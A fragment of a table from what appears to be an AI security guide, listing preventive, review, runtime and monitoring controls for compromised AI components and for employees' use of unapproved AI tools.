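| Compromised components | Use few components and keep credentials out of their reach | Scan model files, review skills and lock package versions | Run components in a sandbox; disable a tool if its description changes | Keep an inventory and test hosted models for unexpected changes |
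| Shadow AI | Offer an approved tool that meets employees' needs | Review the security and contract terms of tools that staff request | Warn employees about risky uploads; block unacceptable services | Check network logs and application permissions for unapproved tools |
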